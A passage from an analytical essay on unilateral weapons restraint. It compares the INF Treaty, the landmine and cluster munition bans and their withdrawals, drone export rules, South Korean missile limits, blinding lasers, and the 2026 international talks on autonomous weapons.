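Russia's motives are less well documented than Soviet motives for making biological weapons. NTI notes that Russia had threatened to leave the INF Treaty in 2007 over American missile defences in Europe. Vladimir Putin also complained that year that other countries near Russia were free to build the missiles it had given up. Both complaints suggest that American compliance with the treaty's missile limits was not enough to reassure Russia, because those limits did not cover missile defences or other countries' missiles. The complaints do not explain why Russia cheated instead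 of leaving openly, but secrecy let it build the missile while the treaty still bound the United States.

### Cheating by Russia, freedom for China

The United States stayed in the treaty for five years after its first accusation. In December 2017 it announced research on a mobile land-based missile of its own. The treaty allowed such research as long as nobody tested or built the missile. Arms Control Association's *The Post-INF Treaty Crisis* reports that Congress approved $48 million for this work in 2019, less than 0.01 percent of the defence budget. In October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

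The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* records that Trump gave Russia's violation and China's missiles as his two reasons for leaving the treaty. China had never signed it, so it was not cheating when it openly built a large force of the missiles that the United States could not have. Full Russian compliance would have left that force in place. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's missiles would break the treaty if China belonged to it.

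It is hard to say which reason mattered more. The United States had stayed in the treaty for decades despite Chinese missiles, which suggests that the Russian violation was decisive. The violation also made leaving easier to defend. NATO's secretary-general said that the alliance fully supported the American decision, and European allies would have had less reason to accept the loss of the treaty if the United States had left only because of Chinese missiles.

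On the other hand, Washington had not always left treaties when Moscow broke them. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) recall that the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States stayed in that treaty and negotiated the INF Treaty while the dispute was open. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989. Egel and Vaynman also say that Soviet breaches of SALT II, an agreement on long-range nuclear forces, did not cause it to collapse. That example is weaker because SALT II never came into force, and in 1986 President Reagan cited Soviet violations when he stopped observing its limits.

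Most likely, Russia's cheating gave the United States grounds to leave the treaty and China's build-up gave it a use for the missiles. The first overseas deployment of the US Army's new land-based missile launcher, the Typhon, supports this explanation. In April 2024 the Army sent it to the Philippines, where Tomahawks can reach the Chinese coast.

China's behaviour is weak evidence of how rivals respond to restraint. It wanted missiles that could threaten Taiwan and keep American ships and bases at a distance, and it would probably have wanted them even without the treaty. The treaty may have made them more valuable, because the United States could not answer with land-based missiles of its own, but there is no good evidence that the treaty caused China to build more.

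### What followed the treaty's end

The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days after the treaty ended and a ballistic missile on 12 December 2019. Both flew more than 500 kilometres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*. The first test came so quickly because it used a Tomahawk, fired from an MK-41 launcher of the kind Russia had complained about. Putin had warned in December 2018 that Russia could also easily put air- and sea-launched missiles "on the ground, if need be", the Arms Control Association reported.

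Deployment was slower. The Typhon reached the Philippines almost five years after the treaty ended. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025 it said it would no longer observe its self-imposed limits on deploying such missiles, and blamed American deployments in Europe and Asia. That December, Belarus said Oreshnik missiles had arrived on its territory.

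Each side therefore has missiles that the treaty banned and cites the other's as a reason for its own. This resembles an arms race in some ways, but the build-up was slow at first, and part of the American effort is directed at China. Russia's explanation is doubtful because it had used the Oreshnik in war nine months before it dropped its limits. Its war in Ukraine would have given it a reason to build missiles even if the United States had built none.

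### How the cases fit the three models

| | Biological weapons | Intermediate-range missiles |
|---|---|---|
| What the United States gave up | A weapon it thought had little military use | Land-based missiles, while it kept similar ones at sea and in the air |
| What Moscow gained | A large secret programme with poor means of delivery | A mobile missile with a forbidden range |
| Delay before exposure | About 18 years, with strong suspicion after 1979 | About five years from the first tests to the public accusation |
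| American response | Protests, visits and defences | Protests and research, then withdrawal and new missiles |
| Arms race | No | A slow build-up, partly in reaction to the other side |

Both cases fit the prisoner's dilemma in one respect, since the Soviet Union could arm while its rival held back. The long delays before discovery also made cheating attractive. In the repeated game described earlier, the patience a state needs to keep its word rises from 0.5 when discovery takes one year to about 0.87 when it takes five years and about 0.96 when it takes 18. But the game assumes that the victim rearms once it discovers the cheating. In the biological case, the Soviet Union did not face that penalty because its rival never rearmed.

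The assurance game predicts that visible restraint will calm a frightened rival. Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons tested this unusually well, because reporters watched the weapons being destroyed and Soviet officials could visit the converted laboratories. It failed to stop the Soviet programme. Soviet leaders may not have been frightened, or they may not have believed what they saw. These explanations are hard to separate because American disinformation spread rumours that the United States was cheating. A state that wants its restraint to reassure a rival should at least avoid spreading such rumours.

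The model in which a rival arms for its own reasons explains more than either game does. Soviet biologists wanted laboratories, Soviet generals worried about China, and Russia later objected to missile defences and to other neighbours' missiles. But the model does not fully explain Russia's secret tests, which let Russia escape the treaty's limits while the United States remained bound by them. This looks like an attempt to exploit restraint.

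Two cases are enough to show that secret cheating, even on an enormous scale, does not always start an arms race. They also suggest that the restrained state's response depends on how much it wants the weapon. They cannot show how often cheating starts an arms race, because historians know only about discovered violations and the restrained state was the United States both times. A country with thousands of nuclear weapons can safely ignore a rival's advantage that might ruin a smaller state.

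Drones are also more useful in battle than germs and easier to hide than missiles. Germs are slow and unpredictable, so an army may lose nothing by going without them, but it can lose men and vehicles every day if it lacks drones. A missile with a range of 1,000 kilometres is large, and satellites and radars can follow its tests, whereas a small autonomous drone fits in a crate and its developers can test the software indoors.

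A secret drone programme, like a secret germ weapons programme, can hide in an ordinary civilian industry, but drones, like the 9M729 missile, are weapons that generals want. If the southern state secretly built autonomous drones, the northern state might take as long to discover them as the West took to discover Biopreparat. The northern state would then have much more reason to build its own than the United States had to resume making anthrax weapons.

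## Treaties and rules that rivals never joined

If a rival openly refuses to sign a treaty, there is no cheating to discover, and a state can decide in advance whether it can accept the rival being free to build the weapon. More than 160 states have made that decision by joining the ban on anti-personnel landmines, which Russia, China and the United States stayed outside. These mines cost less than almost any attack drone.

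### What the landmine ban achieved

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or catches a tripwire. Like an autonomous weapon, it kills without anyone deciding to attack at that moment, but it cannot search for a target.

States first tried to restrict mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where the heaviest users could block anything beyond modest limits. In 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to bypass the CCW and sign a complete ban in Ottawa the following year. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that 122 countries signed in December 1997 and that the treaty came into force in March 1999. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and they have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land. They may keep anti-vehicle mines and mines that a soldier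 sets off by hand.

Most members of the mine ban treaty kept their promises. Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly report of the campaign against mines, lists 94 states that have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines years ago and still hold stocks. Red Cross figures in Newser's *Will a Dangerous Cold War Vestige Come Roaring Back?* show that annual casualties fell from more than 20,000 to about 3,500 over two decades. Casualties have since risen, and MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that mines and other unexploded weapons killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025.

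The ban may also have influenced some states that never accepted it. The United States insisted that it needed mines in Korea, yet *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that it made no new ones, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave no banned mines to anyone until 2024. The treaty does not fully explain this restraint, because the American moratorium on exports dates from 1992, before the treaty existed. American forces also spent much of this period fighting insurgents far from home, where they had little use for fixed minefields. Landmine Monitor lists twelve non-members as producers, but in 2025 only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing mines.

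Armed groups are harder to influence. Improvised mines caused more casualties in 2024 than any other type of mine or leftover explosive. A treaty between governments does little about weapons that people can make in a shed, and small armed drones are almost that easy to make.

### Russian mines and five withdrawals

Russia has laid mines in Ukraine since 2014, and on a huge scale since 2022. Ukraine's foreign ministry, quoted in Global Rift, calls this "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Ukraine belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids it to respond with mines of its own. But it never finished destroying its Soviet stockpile, and Landmine Monitor reports increasing signs that Ukraine has been using mines and that Ukrainian companies and individuals are making them. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty does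 not allow suspension. It also does not let a country withdraw while at war.

Five of Russia's neighbours left the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, while they were at peace. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawal on 18 March 2025. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence* cites "significantly increased" military threats and their forces' need for "flexibility and freedom of choice". In April, Finland announced that it also intended to leave. Withdrawal takes effect six months after formal notice, which was 27 December 2025 for the three Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland.

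These reasons reflect a change in how likely Russia's neighbours thought an invasion was, and have little to do with any change in Russia's stock of mines. Russia had mines throughout the years when its neighbours were giving theirs up, and Finland went on destroying its own after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The Lieber Institute's *Leaving Ottawa* (2025) cites assessments that Russia could be ready to attack a state on NATO's eastern flank within two to five years. Swissinfo also points to doubts about whether President Trump would defend Europe. Those doubts may help explain why Finland gave up mines while it was outside NATO but decided to bring them back two years after joining.

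Still, a dangerous neighbour does not force a state to leave the treaty. Norway also borders Russia, and Newser reports that Norway has not wavered in its support. Norway's border with Russia is short and in the far north, so it may have less use for mines than Finland does.

### How long it takes to get mines back

Finland joined the ban on anti-personnel mines in 2012 and destroyed more than a million of them, but it now wants to buy another million. According to Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026), the armed forces hope to sign contracts by the end of 2027 and expect production to begin by 2028, with deliveries continuing into the 2030s. At €100 each, the mines cost about a quarter as much as the simplest FPV drone. A million would allow about 750 per kilometre of Finland's border with Russia, although the government says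 they will stay in warehouses unless there is an emergency.

Landmines are simple weapons, but production is returning slowly. About six Finnish companies could make the new mine, but the first one may appear almost three years after the government decided to leave the treaty. In July 2025 Lehto (2025), in *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty*, reported that officials expected production in Finland and Lithuania to start sooner, in 2026. Brussels Signal (2025) later gave early 2026 as the date for Lithuania. Poland was still consulting manufacturers in July 2026, according to Geekweek Interia's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają* (2026), and Belma, a firm in Bydgoszcz, hoped to make millions of mines.

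Ukrainians, by contrast, have been making mines during a war. The difference probably comes from procurement rather than engineering, because a government at peace holds tenders, tests samples and writes safety rules. A state that gives up a cheap weapon and expects to get it back within weeks should ask whether its officials can work that fast in peacetime.

### Is the military gain worth it?

Critics of the withdrawals from the mine ban treaty think the governments are giving up a lot for very little. The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?* argues that the mines have limited tactical use and that governments seem to be leaving mainly to show determination. Toombs, in *Why states should remain in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*, describes the treaty as a rare case of global agreement that the mines' harm to people far outweighs any limited military use.

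Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, answer that the war in Ukraine has shown the mines' "continuing military utility". An article in War on the Rocks argues more specifically that mines would help the Baltic states and Poland make up for their shortage of soldiers.

Russian minefields slowed Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, but they combined anti-personnel mines, which the Ottawa Treaty bans, with anti-vehicle mines, which it allows. Anti-personnel mines make such a minefield harder to clear because they endanger the soldiers sent to do it. It is hard to tell how much they added in Ukraine, because artillery and drones covered the same ground. The argument that mines make up for limited manpower seems sound for a small army with a long border, but it would also support buying more anti-vehicle mines and drones, which Finland could have done without leaving the treaty.

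Russia had inherited an enormous Soviet stock of mines, and it wanted to hold captured land against tanks and infantry. It would have wanted that however many mines Ukraine kept, and nothing suggests that it laid more because Ukraine had signed the ban.

The withdrawals have not set off an arms race in mines either, and there is good reason to doubt they will. Finland doesn't need to match Russia's stock of mines, because mines aren't used against each other. A mine in Finnish soil also threatens only people who walk there, so Russia has little cause to respond with more mines. An autonomous drone, by contrast, can be used against an invader or sent across the border to attack, and a neighbour can't tell in advance which its owner intends.

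### Lithuania and cluster munitions

Lithuania had already left another treaty, the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. These are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and then act like mines. Russia, Ukraine, the United States, Finland, Poland, Estonia and Latvia never joined the ban. While Lithuania was a member, the treaty restricted it but not its likely enemy or its nearby allies.

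Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions took effect on 6 March 2025. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Mine Convention Withdrawals* records that the ICRC called the move "unprecedented" and Human Rights Watch called it a "stain" on Lithuania's reputation. Twelve days later, the four ministers recommended leaving the mine treaty. Having already left one treaty and faced criticism for it, Lithuania may have found it easier to leave a second, although the ministers cited only the threat from Russia and Belarus.

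The Stimson Center's *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention* puts much of the blame for withdrawals from the landmine convention on the United States, which began supplying Ukraine with anti-personnel mines in November 2024 after decades of acting almost like a member. That may have made it easier for allies to leave. But Lithuania had given notice two months earlier that it would leave the cluster munitions convention, so at least one of these governments was already moving in this direction. By then, though, the United States had been sending Ukraine cluster munitions for over a year. In December 2025 the United States also relaxed its own mine policy when Hegseth ordered new rules that let American commanders use mines anywhere in the world, provided the mines become inactive after a time.

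In 2022 CNAS still counted both bans as largely successful. The same study quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who thinks it would be difficult to call a ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon have not ratified it. By her test, the mine ban was hard to call successful long before any member left. It reduced the number of mines in the world but did not protect its members from the neighbour they feared most.

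### Rules on exporting armed drones

A state can also keep a weapon but refuse to sell it. The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987, when seven industrial democracies agreed on guidelines to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. The strictest category covers any rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Under the guidelines, which are not legally binding, members should refuse nearly all exports of these.

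The American Reaper drone is well above both thresholds. The United States sold it to a few close allies, such as Britain, but turned down other governments that wanted armed drones, including Jordan's. China, which does not belong to the regime, sold armed drones to Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others. They were not a perfect substitute, since Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019, only a few years after it got them.

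Much of the gap in the Missile Technology Control Regime came from its 500-kilogram payload limit, which its founders set with nuclear missiles in mind. A drone needs to carry only a few small guided bombs to be useful. Turkey has been a member since 1997 and has still sold its Bayraktar TB2 to dozens of countries. The TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, so the strictest rules do not apply to it. China's position outside the regime therefore explains only part of the gap, and even its larger Wing Loong II has a reported payload of 480 kilograms, just under the limit.

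In *Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022), Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann studied which countries acquired armed drones between 1994 and 2019. Until 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to seek and obtain armed drones. The researchers attribute this partly to China, which began exporting them around then and was willing to sell to governments that the United States would not supply.

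That is reasonable evidence that American restraint failed to keep armed drones from these buyers, but weaker evidence that it caused China to sell. China wanted money and influence, and would probably have offered cheaper drones even if the United States had sold Reapers to everyone. Demand was also rising for other reasons. Fuhrmann and Horowitz's earlier study, *Droning On* (2017), linked the spread of drones to territorial disputes and terrorism, among other things. Several wars also began in the Middle East after 2011.

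The United States has loosened its rules on drone exports. In 2015 the Obama administration set out conditions under which it would consider exports of armed drones. In 2018 the Trump administration let companies sell them directly to foreign governments. Two years later it decided to treat drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as part of a less strict category under the Missile Technology Control Regime. It complained that the old standards gave countries outside the regime an unfair advantage. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review sales of large drones much as it reviews sales of fighter aircraft.

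American officials were reacting to rivals' drone sales rather than their arsenals. The United States already had the best armed drones, and Chinese sales to Iraq did not make it less safe at home. But it was losing customers and some influence over how they fought. That was enough to weaken its restraint, perhaps because the restraint did not seem to be stopping anyone.

### South Korea's missile limits

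South Korea restrained its missile programme under American pressure, while North Korea made no such commitment and went ahead with its own. South Korea tested its first ballistic missile in 1978. The United States had recently pushed it to abandon a secret nuclear weapons programme and worried about what the missile might eventually carry. Under guidelines the two governments agreed in 1979, South Korea limited the range and payload of its missiles and got American missile technology in return.

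| Year | Limit on South Korean ballistic missiles | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km with a 500 kg payload | South Korea's first missile test, in 1978 |
| 2001 | 300 km with 500 kg | A North Korean rocket flew over Japan in 1998 |
| 2012 | 800 km with 500 kg, or more at shorter range | North Korean attacks in 2010 and a long-range rocket launch in April 2012 |
| 2017 | 800 km with any payload | North Korea's sixth nuclear test, two months earlier |
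| 2021 | None | A summit between Presidents Moon Jae-in and Joe Biden |

South Korea pressed for longer ranges and heavier warheads, and the United States agreed in steps. The 2001 limit matched the threshold of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which South Korea joined that year. The last step had no obvious trigger, since North Korea had not tested an intercontinental missile for more than three years. The United States may by then have welcomed having an ally with longer-range missiles close to China.

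For most of this time the gap was wide. North Korea tested copies of the Soviet Scud in 1984 and by the 1990s had a missile that could reach Japan. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 and a missile that could probably reach the American mainland in 2017. The South's restraint did not reassure the North enough to stop it from arming. There is no good evidence that this restraint encouraged the North either, because North Korea was also arming against the United States, whose forces were under no such limit.

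North Korean state media called the decision to end the limits a hostile act, and in 2022 North Korea fired more missiles than in any earlier year. But North Korea was probably following its own plan rather than reacting to the decision, because Kim Jong Un had announced a long list of new weapons in January 2021, four months before the summit.

South Korea could tolerate the gap because American troops were stationed there and the United States promised to defend it, with nuclear weapons if necessary. From 2001 the guidelines also allowed it to build cruise missiles of any range as a substitute, as long as the payload stayed under 500 kilograms. It developed some that could fly more than 1,000 kilometres.

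South Korea's engineers also stayed in practice by building the ballistic missiles that each version of the guidelines allowed. In 2017, South Korea tested a missile with a range of 800 kilometres, less than five years after the limit rose to that distance. In 2020, it tested one with a two-tonne warhead, less than three years after the payload limit ended. Although these missiles are far more complicated than landmines, South Korea took about as long to test the second one as Finland expects to take to start making mines.

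### Why nobody uses blinding lasers

In October 1995 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to ban the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The United States, Russia and China all eventually joined the ban, so this is mostly a case of mutual restraint. But some states, including North Korea and Iran, never joined, and no member seems to have decided it needed blinding lasers because of them. No army is known to have used such a weapon on a large scale since.

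Campaigners often cite the ban on blinding lasers as proof that law can stop a weapon before it spreads. Sceptics reply that armies hardly wanted these lasers, because they need a clear line of sight and do little that a rifle cannot. CNAS points out that the ban still allows "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily, so an army can get much the same effect on the battlefield without breaking the rules.

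Low military value only partly explains the restraint on blinding lasers. In 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a laser that could damage eyes at a distance of kilometres, and the US Army was about to buy a portable laser that could have blinded people. The Pentagon cancelled the US laser that October. At least some officers in both countries must have thought these weapons worth having. Most likely, the weapon was useful enough to attract a few buyers but not useful enough for governments to keep it despite public disgust. The law then made it harder for anyone to change their mind. If blinding lasers had turned out to win battles, the law would have been much harder to uphold, and nobody knows whether it would have held.

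### What separates the cases

| Case | Threat | Usefulness of the weapon | Substitutes and allies | What became of the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines: Finland, Poland and the Baltic states | Russia, across a land border | Disputed, but higher in an invasion | Anti-vehicle mines, drones, NATO | Ended in 2025 and 2026 |
| Cluster munitions: Lithuania | The same | High for artillery | Ordinary shells, NATO | Ended in 2025 |
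| Armed drone exports: the United States | Lost sales and influence | High for the buyers | Buyers turned to China and Turkey | Loosened in steps from 2015 |
| Ballistic missiles: South Korea | North Korea, about 50 km from Seoul | High | Cruise missiles, American protection | Loosened from 2001, ended in 2021 |
| Blinding lasers: CCW members | Slight | Low | Dazzlers, ordinary guns | Held |

The only restraint that held without loosening was on the weapon armies wanted least. This is consistent with what Lamberth and Scharre found across a much larger set of cases. But a weapon's usefulness depends on the threat a country faces. Mines were of little use to Finland in 2012, when hardly anyone expected an invasion, and of more use in 2025, although the mines had barely changed. A government that gives up autonomous drones when it faces little threat may judge them very differently once troops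 gather across the border.

States could tolerate a gap in weapons for a long time. The Baltic states went without mines for about twenty years while Russia had millions, and South Korea accepted some limit on its missiles for 42 years. These states dropped their limits, or asked for looser ones, when they came to expect an attack or when a rival did something that frightened them, not as soon as the rival pulled ahead.

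Allies helped sustain restraint, but only as long as the restrained state trusted them. American protection let South Korea accept shorter-range missiles than its enemy had, but NATO membership did not keep Finland in the mine ban. Substitutes could support restraint or undermine it. Cruise missiles made South Korea's limits bearable, while American limits on drone exports looked pointless because buyers could get drones from China or Turkey.

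How quickly a state could return to a weapon depended less on the weapon's price than on whether the state had kept the means to make it. Finland destroyed its mines and has to build a new production line. South Korea never stopped making missiles, so its engineers were ready each time the limit changed. A state that gave up autonomous drones but kept building human-piloted ones would be closer to South Korea's position.

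## What states are doing now about autonomous weapons

There is no treaty on autonomous weapons, though most states say they want one. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee to urge members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to start negotiating. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China was one of nine states to abstain, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*, 2026). The 163 votes are weak evidence of restraint, because a government can vote for a treaty without giving anything up, and probably few of those states had an autonomous weapons programme to stop.

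### How the Geneva conference ended

The CCW's 128 members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what their expert group should do next, with three main proposals to choose from. One came from Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee on the subject, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

| Proposal | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
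|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A draft protocol, binding on states that join it | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| What the members adopted | An instrument whose legal status they left open | 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that states could apply a non-binding document immediately and revise it as the technology changed. It also said that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use it properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Most of the other governments replied that those laws were not written for machines that choose targets, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of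 treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts almost 100 states as supporting a treaty, apparently including some that were only open to negotiating one. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

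On the first day, Russia used the consensus rule to block the agenda. The members never adopted one, so they held informal talks instead. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed through the last night. By Friday afternoon, the draft called for negotiations on a "framework protocol", although nobody seemed sure what that was. The treaty's supporters then made several concessions. Under the draft at about two in the morning, the group would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced the first, and the second had disappeared. Negotiators announced the deal an hour later. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the treaty's supporters had been afraid of leaving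 with nothing.

Løvold favours a treaty and calls the result a process with "no clear content". The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it "a significant step forward", while Swissinfo described it as a "minimal consensus" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The decision offers some support for both views. In 2023 the members asked the expert group only for "a set of elements of an instrument", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Now they want the instrument itself and a recommendation on whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. But the group must agree its report by consensus, so either Russia or the United States can stop it from recommending a protocol in 2028.

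The conference also endorsed the elements the group had agreed on in September. Under these, a responsible human command should oversee autonomous weapons, limit the kinds of target, area and duration of an attack, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. The ICRC complained that the group had mostly restated general principles because it could not agree on what to prohibit. The group's description of an autonomous weapon also excludes any case in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and timing. It would therefore usually exclude a drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked.

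The need for consensus keeps the rules weak, but it also gives governments some protection from restraining themselves alone, since Russia would have to accept the text before it bound anyone else. However, a CCW protocol binds only the members that join it, so Russia could let a protocol on autonomous weapons through in 2028 and then decline to join. By May 2026, 111 of the CCW's 128 members had joined its protocol on blinding lasers.

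### The summit in A Coruña

Governments have found it hard to agree even on voluntary principles. In February 2026, representatives of 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that only 35 signed the final document, and that the United States, China, Russia and Israel were among those that declined. More than 60 countries, including the United States, had signed a similar document in Seoul in 2024. China had endorsed the first summit's document, in The Hague in 2023, but not the Seoul one.

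The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told reporters in A Coruña that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remained unrestricted. His government still signed the document, as did Britain, South Korea and Ukraine, and none of them gave up a weapon by doing so. The document asks states to keep people responsible for military AI from design to use, which a state at war can accept while it continues to build drones. The signatures are therefore poor evidence of which states are restrained. The refusals are slightly more informative, since the United States rejected in 2026 roughly what it had accepted in 2024, and the main change in between was its own government.

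### What the armed states say and do

Official American policy is still the Pentagon's directive on human judgment, which President Trump ordered it to update in June 2026. The political message has been less cautious. Hiebert cites a January 2026 memo in which Pete Hegseth called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to the military's use of AI. In October the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. DefenseScoop reported in December that an internal memo scheduled the command to begin operating on 1 October 2027. For now, the command is mostly a plan, as is the very large budget request that Congress has not approved.

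One American company, Anthropic, did try to hold back on its own. It refused to license its AI model, Claude, for fully autonomous lethal weapons, at least until it could be sure that they would not attack civilians or friendly troops. It also refused to allow domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from military business, and signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI the same day. OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud, so that nobody could build them directly into a weapon. A customer with several suppliers can evidently replace a reluctant one within hours. But the episode has little to do with cheap drones, whose guidance software is far smaller than a chatbot and comes from other firms.

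China has taken a position that constrains it very little. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In 2022 it said the weapons it would ban are ones that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started and that can learn on their own in ways that exceed human expectations. Few militaries would want such a weapon. Researchers at Georgetown University reviewed thousands of the Chinese military's procurement requests since 2022 and found that it was "prototyping" AI to pilot unmanned combat vehicles and to find and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. These requests show what the military wants, but not necessarily what works or what it has bought.

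Russia's conduct is fairly consistent with what it says about autonomous weapons. One of its diplomats told a UN meeting in 2023 that many delegations' priority was human control, but that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different". Russia has opposed new rules ever since, and it has used the V2U drone in Ukraine. In November 2025 it established a separate branch of its armed forces for drones.

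Ukraine had created its own drone branch the year before. In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then its minister for digital affairs, called fully autonomous killer drones "a logical and inevitable next step". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists Ukraine with Russia, China and the United States among the states that wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the CCW's description of the weapons, which would narrow the rules. So neither side in the largest drone war yet has forgone autonomous weapons.

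### What treaty supporters have given up

The seven states that proposed a protocol for 2027 have few dangerous neighbours. Panama has no army, Austria and Ireland are neutral and have small defence budgets, and Mexico is not preparing for a war with another state. None of the seven is known to have cancelled an autonomous weapon because of its position on a treaty.

Belgium came closest to a unilateral commitment. In 2018 its parliament passed a resolution asking the government to work for a ban and to keep such weapons out of the Belgian armed forces. The resolution does not bind the government, but it was a public promise that did not depend on other countries acting first. Like South Korea with its short-range missiles, however, Belgium can hold back because others would help to defend it, and several of its NATO allies accept no such limit.

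New Zealand has called for a ban on some autonomous weapons and limits on others since 2021. Its two frigates carry the Phalanx, an automatic gun that can detect, track and shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for a sailor to approve the target. Read literally, most definitions of an autonomous weapon include the Phalanx. New Zealand's policy allows it to keep the guns because the policy is aimed at weapons that people cannot sufficiently predict or control. This distinction is sensible, but it means New Zealand can support prohibiting weapons it has never had without giving up the one it needs.

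Pakistan is a more useful case because it has a hostile neighbour. It called for a ban in 2013, before almost any other state, and told the November conference that its decision would determine the CCW's credibility. India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Pakistan's position therefore resembles the northern state's, except that Pakistan has not shown restraint. It has bought armed drones from China and Turkey, and in May 2025 it and India sent large numbers of drones against each other, most of them remotely controlled or flying to set coordinates. Pakistan wants a limit that would also bind India, and has never offered to accept one alone.

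Japan told the UN in 2024 that it had no intention of developing lethal weapons that work with no human involvement, but it prefers "effective rules" to legally binding ones. Its neighbours include China, Russia and North Korea, none of which voted for the October resolution. 日本時事新聞 argues that Japan's caution makes sense because a protocol that these countries stayed out of would bind Japan without restricting their weapons.

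Of these countries, Japan looks most like a restrained state with unrestrained rivals, but its restraint is narrow. The budget its government approved in December 2025 included about ¥100 billion (some $640 million) for a coastal defence that will use large numbers of aerial, surface and underwater drones. Japan's statement allows these drones as long as a person has some part in their attacks. China would find it hard to exploit a limit that leaves Japan so free, and nothing suggests that China has built more drones because of it.

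### Jamming and its answers in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine best shows why armies add autonomy to cheap drones. In May 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Russian jamming was a major cause, because most of the drones relied on a radio link to the pilot and on satellite navigation, and a jammer can drown out both signals.

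Pilots first tried switching to other frequencies, but the Russians built jammers to cover those as well. By July 2024, most FPV units were hitting their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time, and new pilots might manage only 10 percent, Max Makarchuk told Reuters. Makarchuk, who was in charge of AI at Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defence technology, thought that drones with AI guidance could reach about 80 percent. Jamming is strongest close to the target, so a drone that can steer itself for the last few hundred metres avoids the worst of it. Brave1 existed to promote such technology, so his estimate was partly promotional, but even a smaller improvement would appeal to an army losing most of its drones.

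Ukrainian companies were already supplying guidance modules of this kind in 2024. In July 2025 the American-German firm Auterion said it would deliver 33,000 more by the end of the year, and the Pentagon was paying for them.

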